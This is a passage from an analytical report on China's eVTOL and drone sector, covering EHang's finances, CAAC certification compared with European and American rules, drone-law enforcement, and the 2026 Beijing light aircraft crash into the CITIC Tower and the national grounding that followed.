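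EHang has delivered about 470 EH216-series aircraft since the start of 2024, but only two companies in China hold certificates to carry passengers in them. Some of the aircraft went abroad, and some are for firefighting or cargo. Even so, many buyers have probably paid for aircraft in the hope of a market that has not opened yet. In the second quarter, EHang also recorded higher expected losses from customers who may not pay.

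Moran gives a list price of 2.39 million yuan. At 299 yuan a flight with one passenger, an operator would need about 8,000 flights to recover the price of the aircraft, before paying for crew, batteries or the site. EHang says a vehicle for cooling the batteries lets each aircraft make 12 to 15 flights a day. At that rate, recovering the price would take about a year and a half to two years if every flight were full and no days were lost to rain. One aircraft could have handled all the traffic in Hefei so far.

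In March EHang announced that its plant in Yunfu, Guangdong, could now make 1,000 eVTOLs a year, but 2026 deliveries are running at fewer than 100 a year. Light-show drones and cargo and firefighting aircraft are meant to use part of the spare capacity.

Financial strain can affect safety, because training and maintenance are easy to cut. 证券时报 reports that EHang's cost-cutting is not supposed to touch safety spending, product quality or core research. Research spending rose in the second quarter, but mainly because of share awards to staff. EHang had 929 million yuan in cash and investments at the end of June, about 200 million less than six months earlier. At that rate the money would last around two years, so EHang isn't under immediate pressure to start selling seats, though its investors may want it to start soon.

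### Trials abroad

The wait in China has made foreign markets more important to EHang, and the first paying members of the public may board an EH216-S in another country. Thailand looks closest to starting such flights. EHang and the Thai aviation regulator began a sandbox trial there in October 2025, with repeated flights in Bangkok, and EHang aims to get a Thai commercial operation certificate before the end of 2026. In September, EHang and the regulator agreed with the Phuket provincial government to set up a working group on a service there, according to 证券时报.

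Other flights have been demonstrations. The EH216-S carried people near Mount Fuji in Japan in October 2025 and in central Doha, Qatar, the following month. The Doha flights went between points in a dense city, which the Chinese data sheet does not allow. In 2026 the aircraft made its first passenger flight in Mexico and flew in Switzerland and Kazakhstan. It also flew publicly at Hong Kong's Cyberport from 28 August, and a subsidiary of a local bus group was helping to prepare a commercial service, according to 钛媒体's *亿航智能EH216-S完成香港公开首飞*. The December test in Spain, part of a European Union project, simulated an emergency response and linked the aircraft to Europe's system for managing drone traffic.

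EHang now offers foreign regulators what it calls a Fast Track programme. Hu argues, according to Newsgd, that a regulator can validate an aircraft already certified by another authority more quickly than it can certify one from scratch. Sri Lanka, the first country to join, aims for commercial flights in a sandbox within four months if the aircraft and its operator pass the required assessments.

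Regulators often rely on each other's certificates, and a small agency would struggle to repeat the CAAC's tests. But a certificate is most useful to a second regulator when that regulator can see the methods behind it, and the CAAC has not published the agreed means of compliance for the EH216-S. Sri Lankan officials would also need to keep the data sheet's operating limits or ask EHang for new evidence, and a four-month schedule leaves little time to collect it.

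## How does China's certification of other aircraft compare with Europe's and America's?

EHang wants foreign regulators to rely on the CAAC's approval of one unusual aircraft, but the CAAC has certified others. By January 2026, 19 Chinese models of civil drone and eVTOL had type certificates, according to the Zhongshan government's *ZS firm granted world's 1st hybrid VTOL fixed-wing airworthiness certificate* (2026). None of the eVTOLs among them has a pilot on board. Piloted passenger eVTOLs, which most foreign companies are also trying to certify, were still awaiting certification in December 2026.

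### Certified aircraft and waiting aircraft

| Aircraft | Maker | Carries | Pilot on board | Type certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EH216-S | EHang | two passengers | no | October 2023 |
| V2000CG | AutoFlight | 400 kg of cargo | no | March 2024 |
| E40H | Vertaxi | 50 kg of cargo | no | around December 2025 |
| Flying car | ARIDGE, part of the carmaker XPeng | people | yes | "final stage" in November 2026 |
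| Prosperity | AutoFlight | five people | yes | aimed for 2026, still in testing that November |
| AE200-100 | Aerofugia | six people | yes | aimed for 2026, now 2027 |
| VE25-100 | Volant | passengers | yes | aims for 2027 |
| V5000 | AutoFlight | ten people | yes | aims for 2027 |

AutoFlight's V2000CG is a two-tonne winged cargo aircraft that cruises at 200 kilometres an hour and has a range of 200 kilometres. The CAAC approved the design in March 2024 and the factory later that year, but the first aircraft did not get its airworthiness certificate until 21 July 2025, according to China Daily's *World's first fully certified ton-class eVTOL delivered to Guangzhou* (2025). A Guangzhou transport company received the aircraft the next day. By then AutoFlight had flown the model more than 40,000 kilometres, only about 200 hours at cruising speed, so the case for its safety depends on engineering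 analysis even more than the EH216-S's does.

The company advertises that the V2000CG can fly out of sight of its crew, by day and night, but the certificate may not allow everything the aircraft can do. Ding and colleagues note that the V2000CG has a "special" airworthiness certificate, while the EH216-S has a standard one. That suggests the CAAC put the V2000CG in the restricted category, which bars flights over densely populated areas and in airspace shared with crewed aircraft.

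The E40H is a hybrid cargo drone that can fly 800 kilometres and stay up for ten hours, but it cannot fly above 1,000 metres. Its maximum take-off weight is 150 kilograms, the upper limit of the medium class. United Aircraft's TD550D, an uncrewed helicopter, got its certificate in March 2025, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China's 1st certified unmanned helicopter made in Shenzhen* (2025).

Aerofugia, which belongs to the carmaker Geely, has missed its 2026 target for certifying the AE200-100. In December 2025 its marketing chief, Fei Lan, said the aircraft had passed all its airworthiness reviews and should be certified in 2026 (Li, 2025, *Commercial 'air commute' by flying cars closer to takeoff*). By the middle of 2026 the target was late 2026 at the earliest (Aviation Week, 2026, *Aerofugia Links Battery Gains, Pilot Oversight In AE200 eVTOL Push*). At the Zhuhai air show that December,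 Fei told 证券时报 that the company was aiming for 2027, with small-scale trial services between then and 2030. Either the reviews were not complete in 2025, or the company did not mean every review needed for certification.

AutoFlight's five-seat Prosperity has had a similar delay. In Goldstein's *AutoFlight Targets 2026 For Passenger eVTOL Cert*, a senior executive said certification was on track for 2026. In November 2026 the aircraft was still undergoing compliance tests, according to 中财网's *eVTOL适航验证加速 低空经济产业化落地在即* (2026). AutoFlight also hopes to certify the much larger V5000, which carries one pilot and nine passengers, in 2027.

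Volant made its first piloted circuit flight only in early December 2026. The pilot flew 15.7 kilometres in seven minutes and reached a height of 330 metres, according to 证券时报. A certificate in 2027 would come quickly after that flight. Vertaxi expects a certificate for the M1, its two-tonne passenger model, in 2028 or 2029. The M1 first flew in October 2023.

ARIDGE may be closest to a type certificate for a piloted eVTOL. On 25 November He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chairman, said that the certificate was in its final stage and would be the world's first. If he is right about that, no American or European company had one by then either.

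### From special conditions to general standards

The CAAC also wrote special conditions for piloted eVTOLs, taking clauses from its rules for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers and adding new ones where no existing clause fitted. Aerofugia therefore had to design the AE200-100 while the requirements for the aircraft were still in draft. Ding and colleagues' criticism of case-by-case certification applies to regulators worldwide, including the American one.

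In February 2026 the CAAC formally issued two general standards, according to 经济参考报. One covers powered-lift aircraft, which rise vertically and then fly on wings, and the other covers drones in the restricted category. Manufacturers can now know the requirements before they start designing. Hu Jie, a vice-president of a flying-car company, told the newspaper that regulators had moved from asking whether such aircraft could fly to setting the standard they must meet.

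The CAAC had been moving in this direction for some years. It had already issued trial standards for high-risk fixed-wing cargo drones and for uncrewed helicopters, and a guide to writing special conditions for electric motors. A general standard is hard to write because designs still differ widely. Some eVTOLs tilt their rotors, others have separate propellers for lift and cruising, and a manager at one company told 第一财经 in September that the industry had not settled on a layout. A standard that prescribes particular parts would soon be out of date, so Ding and colleagues recommend safety goals with several accepted ways of meeting them.

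Neither standard seems to fit the EH216-S. It has no wings, so it isn't a powered-lift aircraft in the usual sense, and it carries people, which rules out the restricted category. Unless the CAAC defines powered-lift aircraft more broadly, the next pilotless passenger multicopter will probably need its own special conditions.

Batteries are another gap. Farasis, a battery maker, has asked for a dedicated airworthiness standard for eVTOL batteries, more approved test laboratories, and a rule that each laboratory's results be accepted elsewhere. Li Mingqiang, who runs a rotorcraft innovation centre in Jiangxi, says more broadly that the industry's testing is inadequate and its standards incomplete, so it can't yet guarantee that its aircraft are inherently safe. His centre sells testing services, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

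### Too few certifiers

The standards also matter because the CAAC is short of people who can apply them, according to Zhu Keli, who gave 经济参考报 no figure for the shortage. The makers' schedules give some idea of the workload. The AE200-100, the VE25-100, the passenger V5000 and the DF600 cargo aircraft are all due for certification in 2027. AutoFlight's five-tonne cargo V5000CGH entered the process in May 2026, according to sUAS News' *AutoFlight V5000 Matrix Completes Mixed-Fleet Formation Flight and Launches Airworthiness Certification* (2026). Several makers told 第一财经 that they were queuing, and a year's wait can put a small company that depends on investors' money out of business.

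The CAAC can save staff time by letting manufacturers check more of their own work. Vertaxi ran a design assurance system, an internal organisation that checks the company's designs against the rules, while the E40H was being certified, according to the Pudong government's *Vertaxi's E40H receives world's first TC certificate for hybrid UAVs* (2026). Officials can then inspect the system and sample its results instead of repeating every check. But a company's engineers may be reluctant to report faults because delays would cost their employer money. American regulators similarly delegated much of their checking to Boeing, and congressional investigators criticised the arrangement after two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

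In July 2026 the CAAC also reportedly named four makers of passenger eVTOLs for faster treatment: ARIDGE, EHang, Volant and AutoFlight. They get simpler procedures, priority for their paperwork, and recognition of test results from one stage to the next, according to Gasgoo's *China's CAAC names four eVTOL makers in first airworthiness compliance roster* (2026). Aerofugia is not among them. IT之家's *小鹏汇天等4家企业入围首批民用载人eVTOL适航审定合规名录* (2026) attributes the news to a social media post by He Xiaopeng, whose own company is on the list.

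Reusing test results is reasonable if the aircraft hasn't changed in any way that affects them. Giving a company's paperwork priority doesn't make a test easier, but it moves other applicants back in the queue and may make it awkward for an official to fail a company the agency has publicly singled out.

### The target for catastrophic failures

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the CAAC word their requirements for system failures almost identically. EASA's *Special Condition for Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers high-risk drone flights, requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and never the result of a single failure. The CAAC put the same two requirements into the EH216-S's special conditions seven weeks later. Both agencies drew on a formula that aviation had used for decades.

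EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025) sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each kind of failure. These limits depend on the risk of the operation, which EASA grades from I to VI.

| Worst result of the failure | Risk level V | Risk level VI |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous: for example, loss of the drone with no deaths expected | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
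| Catastrophic: one or more deaths expected | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

Even the strictest of these figures is ten times the airliner figure of one in a billion. In the earlier example of a 1,000-aircraft fleet, it would mean about one catastrophic accident a year instead of one a decade.

The document also defines a "single failure" to include any group of failures that the applicant can't show to be independent. Two batteries that might burn together therefore count as one failure, and if losing both would be catastrophic, the design doesn't meet the requirement, however rarely batteries catch fire. EASA also expects applicants to allow for uncertainty in their estimates of how often parts break. Software doesn't wear out, so a failure rate means little for it. EASA instead specifies how strictly the company must develop and check it. Where a software error could contribute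 to a catastrophe, EASA asks for the second-highest of five levels of strictness.

Operating limits can make the target easier to meet. If a drone flies where a crash is unlikely to kill anyone on the ground, EASA may accept that losing it is hazardous rather than catastrophic, which raises the permitted probability of a loss a hundredfold. That is sensible for a cargo drone but would not work for an aircraft carrying passengers.

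These figures apply only to drones without passengers. For passenger eVTOLs, EASA has separate special conditions with two categories, basic and enhanced. An aircraft needs the stricter, enhanced approval to fly over densely populated areas or carry paying passengers. EASA's published methods limit catastrophic failures for enhanced aircraft to one per billion flight hours, the same as for airliners.

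The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, doesn't set the same safety objective for all types. Its guidance for small aeroplanes long ranged from one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours for the lightest to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. Its 2024 draft policy for powered-lift aircraft similarly scaled the safety objectives to the aircraft's complexity and use, according to Ding and colleagues. The final guidance of July 2025 covers battery-powered aircraft of up to 12,500 pounds (5,670 kilograms) with no more than six passenger seats. AutoFlight's V5000CGH would fall outside it because it is a hybrid and, at 5,700 kilograms, is 30 kilograms over the weight limit.

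The CAAC has not published its figure for the EH216-S, which could be anywhere in the range above.

### Cities, pilots, learned software and public drafts

| | China (CAAC) | Europe (EASA) | United States (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight over cities | not for the EH216-S; cargo drones need a normal certificate | passenger eVTOLs need enhanced approval | mainly a matter for operating rules |
| Pilot on board | not for the EH216-S; yes for the piloted eVTOLs now in the queue | passenger eVTOL rules assume one | powered-lift rules assume one |
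| Learned software | no dedicated requirements | outside the methods for high-risk drones; separate guidance under way | roadmap that starts with low-risk uses |
| Drafts open to comment | yes for the AE200-100's special conditions | yes, including the methods of compliance | yes, including guidance |

The rules on pilots explain much of the gap in dates. The EU's 2024 operating rules for passenger eVTOLs cover aircraft with a pilot on board, and the FAA's rules of the same year for operating powered-lift aircraft set out how their pilots qualify. A company that wanted to sell rides in a pilotless aircraft in either place would have had to wait for rules as well as a certificate. China had special conditions for a pilotless aircraft by February 2022.

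When Ding and colleagues compared the three regulators in late 2025, none had a complete method for approving machine-learning software in an aircraft's critical systems. EASA says that its 2025 methods don't cover artificial intelligence or machine learning, that such systems may need their own kind of demonstration, and that applicants should talk to the agency early. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and intends to write one AI policy for all of aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap keeps the existing safety framework and introduces AI first where an error would do little harm. The CAAC has published less, so an applicant in China would have to work out privately with its certification team how to get such software approved.

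EASA's document is also written for control stations that each control one aircraft, and it states that extra requirements may apply if a station controls more. The EH216-S's special conditions already cover the control of several aircraft from one station.

The CAAC has moved closest to the FAA and EASA in its use of public comment. It sought comment on its draft special conditions for the AE200-100, as the FAA did on its powered-lift guidance. The remaining difference is that the CAAC keeps its methods of compliance private. EASA first publishes its methods as proposals, so an engineer at a rival company or a university can object that a test is too easy.

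### Is the CAAC faster because it is laxer?

Meszaros (2026) points out in *China's Low-altitude Economy Takes Off* that EHang and AutoFlight got their certificates well ahead of Western companies. One explanation is that the CAAC requires less. The agency promotes the industry, has not published its failure targets for the EH216-S, and offers favoured companies a quicker procedure. The other explanation is that the CAAC approved smaller and slower aircraft for narrower uses.

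Piloted aircraft are a useful test of whether the CAAC is lax across the board, because it is judging roughly the same kind of machine as EASA and the FAA. Aerofugia and AutoFlight have both missed their 2026 targets, although they are well funded and the government wants them to succeed. This counts against general laxity, which should have put China far ahead in this group too, but it isn't decisive, since a shortage of certifiers or unfinished engineering would cause the same delays. China would be slightly ahead if ARIDGE gets its certificate soon.

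Narrower use explains the V2000CG's certification well. The aircraft is neither small nor slow, and at cruising speed it has about 16 times the kinetic energy of an EH216-S at its top permitted speed. But it carries no people, and an operator can keep it over water or farmland. Caixin (财新网) reported in August 2026 that cargo aircraft would probably become an industry before passenger aircraft, and its English edition attributed this to cautious regulators.

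The explanation works less well for the EH216-S, whose operating limits mainly protect people on the ground. In Europe, carrying paying passengers is enough to require enhanced approval, so EHang would have faced the strict target even if the aircraft flew only over empty land. The CAAC therefore either held the EH216-S to a target close to one in a billion, which would have been remarkably quick and thorough work, or accepted more risk to passengers than EASA would. Publishing the agreed figure would show which.

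### Which countries accept Chinese certificates?

A foreign regulator's review is the best outside check on the CAAC's work so far, and Indonesia has completed one for an eVTOL. On 3 June 2026 its aviation authority validated the V2000CG's type certificate, the first overseas approval of a Chinese eVTOL, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AutoFlight Wins Indonesian Certification for Cargo eVTOL* (2026). AutoFlight had applied in July 2025. Officials compared the two countries' standards, held several rounds of technical talks, reviewed the documents and inspected the company in China, according to the company's announcement in sUAS News' *AutoFlight V2000CG Granted World’s First eVTOL Overseas Type Certificate Validation in Indonesia* (2026).

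Indonesia's review of the V2000CG took about 11 months, although the aircraft carries no passengers, so the four months Sri Lanka has allowed for the passenger-carrying EH216-S seem short. The review is moderate evidence that the CAAC's file on the V2000CG was in good order. Validation normally relies on the first regulator's tests instead of repeating them, so both reviews could miss an error in the original testing. Indonesia also has a strong interest in an aircraft that needs no runway, because it has more than 17,000 islands.

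Hong Kong and Macao have a closer arrangement. On 30 April 2026 the CAAC (中国民用航空局, 2026) signed an agreement with their aviation authorities under which one of the three leads the approval of a product and the others can accept its work. The lead authority must pass on its mandatory safety instructions for aircraft registered in the other places, and supply the approval documents on request. The others may join the review if invited. They may also issue their own safety instructions if they notify the lead in writing, so Hong Kong can act on a fault in a product certified on the mainland without waiting for the CAAC.

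No country seems to have publicly refused a Chinese eVTOL certificate. That is weak evidence of acceptance, because manufacturers apply first where they expect approval, and neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have validated one. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand have a joint roadmap for recognising one another's eVTOL certificates, but China is not part of that group. ICAO has no common eVTOL standard that would allow Chinese and Western certificates to be compared directly, although several countries have asked it to lead work on one.

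## What do accidents and illegal flights show about oversight?

Regulators certify an aircraft based on a prediction of how safely it will fly, and accidents are the best check on that prediction. Chinese authorities publish detailed figures on how much drones fly, but very little on how often they crash, injure people or disrupt airports. Most of what outsiders know about such incidents comes from cases the police chose to publicise and from one crash in central Beijing.

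### What the CAAC counts

The CAAC's statistical bulletin for 2025 shows 51% more registered drones than a year earlier, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). A review of counter-drone technology, 孙, 李 and colleagues' *低空无人机反制关键技术发展研究* (2026), cites the same bulletin as showing that 38,872 organisations held drone operator certificates at the end of the year, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and that 2.378 million owners had registered. If the certificate holders stay in business, the CAAC's renewal work will also nearly double, to almost 80 certificates every working day.

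There seem to be no public national totals for drone accidents, injuries on the ground, airport disruptions or flights by unregistered drones. Police and courts publish individual cases, but any yearly totals they publish are hard to find.

Outsiders can learn very little about safety from flight hours without an accident count. If drones injured someone on the ground once in every million flight hours, the 45.3 million hours flown in 2025 would mean about 45 injuries. At one injury per 100,000 hours, there would be about 450. Either number is consistent with the public record. Even a complete count of reported accidents would need careful interpretation, because it could include accidents involving unregistered drones, whose flight hours aren't recorded.

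The American regulator, the FAA, publishes more. Reported close encounters between drones and crewed aircraft at American airports nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). Individual reports are unreliable, since a pilot can mistake a balloon for a drone, and the rise may be partly because pilots are reporting more. But because the figures are public, journalists and airlines can notice a bad quarter and ask the regulator about it. The FAA (2026) also announced that in 2025 it fined several drone operators, or suspended or revoked their licences, for flying near sporting events, emergency crews and restricted airspace.

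In China's best-known eVTOL accident, two aircraft made by XPeng's flying-car business, now called ARIDGE, collided in September 2025 while rehearsing for an air show in the north-eastern city of Changchun, and one caught fire on landing. The company blamed insufficient spacing between the aircraft, but that doesn't explain why they were too close. A pilot may have drifted, the planned gap may have been too small, or the instruments may have given the wrong position. More pilot training would address the first problem but not the third. The cause matters beyond air shows because ARIDGE expects a type certificate soon and cities plan to put many aircraft into the same low airspace.

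### Fines, detention and software locks

The authorities are much more open about punishment. ChinaTechNews lists the main penalties under the 2024 drone regulations and the revised Public Security Administration Punishments Law, in force since 1 January 2026.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Flying an unregistered drone | up to 200 yuan; 2,000 to 20,000 yuan in serious cases |
| Flying in controlled airspace without approval | up to 10,000 yuan and loss of the drone |
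| Serious breach of the airspace rules | 5 to 10 days' detention |
| Illegal flight across the border | 10 to 15 days' detention |

The main change is detention, which the police can impose without a trial. A 200-yuan fine is small for a hobbyist with a drone worth several thousand yuan, but a week in custody can get someone fired.

Police used the new law almost immediately. On 5 January a man surnamed Tang flew a drone into the protected zone around a Shanghai airport, and police there punished him and confiscated his equipment, according to 国家应急广播 (2026), the national emergency broadcaster. A day later, police in Fangshan, on the edge of Beijing, found a man flying without approval and detained him for five days.

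More serious cases go to the criminal courts. In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security began a campaign against illegal flights at very high altitude, and in February it published examples. One man bypassed his drone's height limit and flew it above 3,200 metres in July 2025. Another fitted his own battery cells, flew over a military zone and broadcast the flight live. The Huanqiu commentary *公安部打击无人机“黑飞”是精准治理，绝非“广泛打击”* (御风, 2026) cites both cases to argue that the police are targeting a tiny minority and that lawful pilots have nothing to fear.

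The height explains the police's concern. An airliner descending at the usual angle of three degrees passes through 3,200 metres about 60 kilometres from the runway. Equipment at the airport would probably not detect a small drone there, and the crew would have almost no chance of seeing it in time.

Manufacturers build limits into drones to prevent such flights, so the police also pursue people who remove them. Xinhua's *China vows crackdown on illegal drone flight system tampering* (2026) reports that the ministry published ten cases on 18 May. Some of the suspects had helped others get round height limits and no-fly zones for money, or had changed the factory settings for how much a drone may carry. All of them faced criminal measures, which can include arrest or bail. Pursuing sellers is sensible because one person with the right software can unlock hundreds of drones. But ten cases don't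 show how many drones fly without their limits.

The city of Huzhou in Zhejiang has put more effort into prevention. Its police run what they describe as China's first hotline for drone safety. SWAT officers ask callers what they fly, where and why, then take them through the application. The hotline has handled 478 inquiries, and a training centre has taught more than 12,000 operators and hobbyists this year. In the hills of Anji, sensing stations detect unauthorised aircraft, and police drones can take off automatically to inspect them. Police have also penalised hobbyists for flying without permits near scenic areas and residential road junctions.

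The published cases don't show whether illegal flying is becoming rarer. Police choose which cases to publicise, usually to deter others, and the cases over-represent people who are easy to catch, such as someone who broadcasts a flight over a military zone. Nearly all of them also involve deliberate rule-breaking. A delivery drone whose motor fails over an empty street breaks no airspace rule, so it would not appear among them.

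Tough enforcement also hurts lawful users. 御风 describes a social media panic in which people warned one another that anyone flying above 120 metres, or flying at all, would be punished. The Standard's *Mainland drone market cools as drone regulations to be tightened* (2026) reports that demand for drones has weakened and that the NDRC's low-altitude department is looking into the "scan to fly" model to speed up approvals.

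### The crash into Beijing's tallest building

At 5.55 p.m. on 26 June 2026, a two-seat light aircraft flew into the CITIC Tower, a 528-metre skyscraper in Beijing's business district. The crash killed the pilot, the only person on board, and injured 13 other people, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing investigating rare light aircraft crash which killed pilot, injured 13* (2026), a Reuters report. The damage to the tower's exterior was small, a hole where two large glass panels had been. Beijing's previous aircraft crash, in 2022, killed the two pilots of a sightseeing helicopter.

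A pilot was flying the aircraft, so the crash is evidence about surveillance and airspace control, not autonomous flight.

The incident happened in some of the most closely guarded airspace in China. The tower is about six kilometres from the Forbidden City and close to Zhongnanhai, the compound where the country's leaders work. All low flights in Beijing needed approval. Drones have software to keep them out of prohibited zones, but a light aeroplane does not, so its pilot can fly into them.

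The aircraft was an Aurora SA60L, a single-engine model made by the Chinese company Sunward. It came from Pinggu, a suburban district about 50 kilometres away. The tracking service Flightradar24 recorded it in the air at about 5.30 p.m. It flew a wide circle, then headed for the city centre. The track ends at 5.55 p.m. over Chaoyang, the district where the tower stands.

Those 25 minutes are the most important detail for judging oversight. Li Wei, a counter-terrorism specialist at a government think tank, argued that controllers and air defence had little time to react (Wei, 2026, *Why a light plane crash in Beijing created a security dilemma*). At 200 kilometres an hour, the aircraft would have covered the last 50 kilometres in 15 minutes. In that time someone had to notice it, decide whether the pilot was lost, ill or hostile, and choose what to do. Shooting it down over a crowded district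 could have killed more people than the crash did.

Li also raised the possibility that the transponder, which transmits an aircraft's position, was off. Flightradar24, a commercial website, tracked the aircraft until the time of impact, which makes this less likely. If the transponder was on, the authorities probably had enough information to see the aircraft coming. The weakness would then be in how they acted on its position, and more sensors would not fix that. One person interviewed for Reuters' *Beijing Plane Crash Exposes Safety Gaps in China's Low-Altitude Flights* (2026) saw a gap in the authorities' ability to prevent such an incident, whether intentional or not.

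### The grounding

By Monday 29 June, light aircraft in much of the country had stopped flying. The Financial Times reported a nationwide airspace control order on recreational flights, which the authorities had not announced, according to Reuters' *China grounds light aircraft after Beijing tower crash, FT reports* (2026). Singapore's 联合早报, in *据报除应急救援外 中国通用航空业务全面停飞* (2026), reported a wider halt to all general aviation except emergency rescue. Shares in companies linked to the low-altitude economy fell the same day.

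Reporters who phoned operators over the next two days got different answers. The replies in the table come from Reuters and from *China said to restrict small aircraft after Beijing tower crash* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times.

| Operator | Where | What staff told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Capital Helicopter | Beijing | suspended; a "nationwide suspension" |
| Qingdao Hengyi General Aviation | Qingdao, on the east coast | suspended because of control measures |
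| Hebei Zhiyuan Airlines | northern China | all flying grounded nationwide |
| Jianxin General Aviation | northern China | all flying grounded |
| Hongyan General Aviation | Sichuan, Guangdong and Xinjiang | training and experience flights running normally |
| A flight school | Hubei, in central China | taking bookings for the weekend |

Either the order had exceptions or it had not reached everyone. The second is easy to believe, because people seem to have passed on the instructions by telephone. An aviation analyst, who spoke anonymously to Jennings (2026) for *China restricts low-altitude aviation near Beijing after plane crash*, said there was no public written order and that people in the business told one another, since they "are acquaintances".

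The same analyst said police now had to review the background of pilots flying below 1,000 metres within 300 kilometres of central Beijing, a distance chosen because it is the range of most small aircraft. The area covers about 283,000 square kilometres, more than the United Kingdom. The checks affected flights over the Great Wall, mountain tours and some farm flying, but the analyst expected little effect on drones and pilotless air taxis, which were already banned from much of the area. Taiwan's 三立新聞網, in *北京第一高樓遭撞！傳中國官方下令：通用航空全面停飛* (2026), had reported a similar 300-kilometre rule on 29 June that also included physical and psychological assessments of pilots. Neither account is official confirmation.

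### Silence and deleted posts

Censors blocked and deleted social media posts about the crash on the day it happened, and state media did not report it at first, according to the German article *Kleinflugzeug fliegt gegen Hochhaus in Peking* (2026). Reuters journalists saw police near the tower telling bystanders to delete photos and videos from their phones.

The first official account came the next day from the Chaoyang district government, which has no role in aviation safety. It gave the time, the type of aircraft and the number of casualties, but did not name the building or the pilot. Beijing Daily, a state newspaper, republished it. By 1 July neither Xinhua nor the state broadcaster CCTV had reported the crash, and the CAAC had not answered Reuters' questions.

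For a few days, the companies that most needed information from the regulator had none. Beijing Capital Helicopter told Reuters that it was still waiting for an official notice and that the halt might last one or two months. Without that notice, a company can't tell whether to check its engines, pilots or fences.

### What the investigation found

The Chaoyang authorities announced the outcome of the investigation on 2 July. The pilot was a 66-year-old man surnamed Liu who had held a sport pilot's licence since 2021 and a private licence since 2024. After an accompanied flight, he flew alone, left his assigned area, lost contact with the airfield and hit the tower. Investigators found that he had long suffered from insomnia and anxiety and had written in his diary about ending his life. *北京高樓遭飛機撞擊調查出爐* (陳, 2026) reports that they classified the crash as a case of endangering public safety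 for personal reasons. None of the injured was in danger, and one had already left hospital.

English-language reports were more direct. Ryan (2026), in *Chinese Authorities Say Beijing Tower Crash Was Deliberate*, reported that the authorities had found the crash intentional, while Aviation Week's *Light Aircraft's Beijing Skyscraper Crash Blamed On 'Personal Reasons'* (2026) emphasised the pilot's suicidal thoughts.

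The finding came within six days and is plausible. It explains why the pilot did it, but the published account leaves out how he was able to. Airfield staff lost contact with an aircraft that had left its area, yet the announcement omits when they noticed, whom they called, and whether a controller or the air force tried to respond, all of which another airfield would need to know.

中央社's *北京「中國尊」飛機撞擊事件 2家輕航業者被停業* (2026) confirms that on 20 July the CAAC's North China office ordered two related companies, Dongshi Shuangyue and Dongshi Kunpeng, to stop all business. According to 星島日報's *小型飛機撞擊北京中信大廈事件後續* (2026), the office's stated reason was that neither company had flown for a long time, so it couldn't confirm that their pilots were qualified or their aircraft airworthy. This is puzzling, because a promotional video from 2024 showed Dongshi Shuangyue as the owner and operator of the aircraft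 that crashed, and the Financial Times reported that the company owned it.

The aircraft may have changed owners, another company may have been operating it, or the office may have counted the weeks of the grounding as inactivity. If Dongshi Shuangyue had stopped flying long before June, someone else was responsible for the aircraft that day, and the public doesn't know who. Otherwise, the official reason for closing the company is wrong. Either way, the order shows that the CAAC had doubts about a licensed company and did not act on them before the crash.

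### The return to flying

Some flights resumed in early September, 72 days after the crash. On 5 September, a branch of the Civil Aviation Flight University of China told its students that those who were ready could start solo flights and some instruction the next day, with instruction limited to one hour a day, according to 财新网's *排查整治两月后 通用航空飞行部分恢复* (2026).

The university was not typical of the whole country. To resume, each operator had to check its staff, aircraft and safety management and then pass a review, so its restart date depended on what the checks found and how fast officials worked. Several people in the industry told 财新网 that companies had been affected to very different degrees and were resuming at different speeds.

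The checks are also poorly suited to the cause, since inspecting engines and manuals would not have stopped a licensed pilot in a sound aircraft. Psychological screening is more relevant, but pilots who expect to lose their licence for admitting anxiety have good reason to hide it. The most direct remedy would be an automatic alarm when an aircraft leaves its assigned area, and a rule on who must respond. The authorities may have introduced these measures, but they have not announced them.

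### Control and learning

The episode can be read as proof that Chinese authorities can stop a dangerous activity quickly. They halted much of the country's light flying in three days, without waiting for a court, a consultation or a finding on the cause. They were more careful about the restart, requiring each operator to pass a review. Regulators in many countries would struggle to act as fast, and authorities that cared only about promoting growth would not have grounded part of a favoured industry for a whole summer.

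It is less certain how far this power extends. Crewed flying is a tiny part of the low-altitude economy, and most of the roughly 800 companies that do it work from known airfields, with licensed pilots and aircraft too big to hide. Drones belong to more than two million registered owners and an unknown number of unregistered ones. The authorities could probably ground the delivery networks by calling the handful of large companies that run them. To stop everybody else, they would have to detect the drones, which is hardest when the drones don't transmit their identity.

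On another reading, a sudden stop with little explanation makes it harder to learn from an accident. Under ICAO's standards, accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. In the Beijing case, the public received a finding about blame. Even if the CAAC carried out a thorough technical inquiry and passed the lessons to controllers and the air force, operators in Sichuan, foreign regulators and independent researchers would have learned nothing from it.

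It is reasonable to withhold the aeroplane's route and the response times, because a detailed account of how it reached the centre of Beijing could help someone repeat the flight. Limiting publicity about a suicide is also sensible because it can prompt imitation. But these reasons don't explain deleting witnesses' videos, leaving companies to learn of an order by telephone, or publishing no accident totals for flights unrelated to the capital's defences.

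The defence is weaker still for drones and eVTOLs, whose accidents will more often come from a battery, a software error or a wrong altitude reading than from a pilot's state of mind. Other manufacturers may be using the same part, and they can correct the fault only if someone tells them about it. If one company's accident can ground its competitors for two months without explanation, each company also has a stronger reason to hide its near misses.

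## What does the case show about governing fast deployment of AI?

Most aircraft in the low-altitude economy follow routes that people set in advance, and Chinese rules assume that a person can take over. The case is therefore good evidence of how a government handles automated machines that spread quickly, but only indirect evidence about AI. AI regulators could still copy several of the aviation regulators' methods if they can meet the conditions each one needs to work.

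### Methods that could carry over

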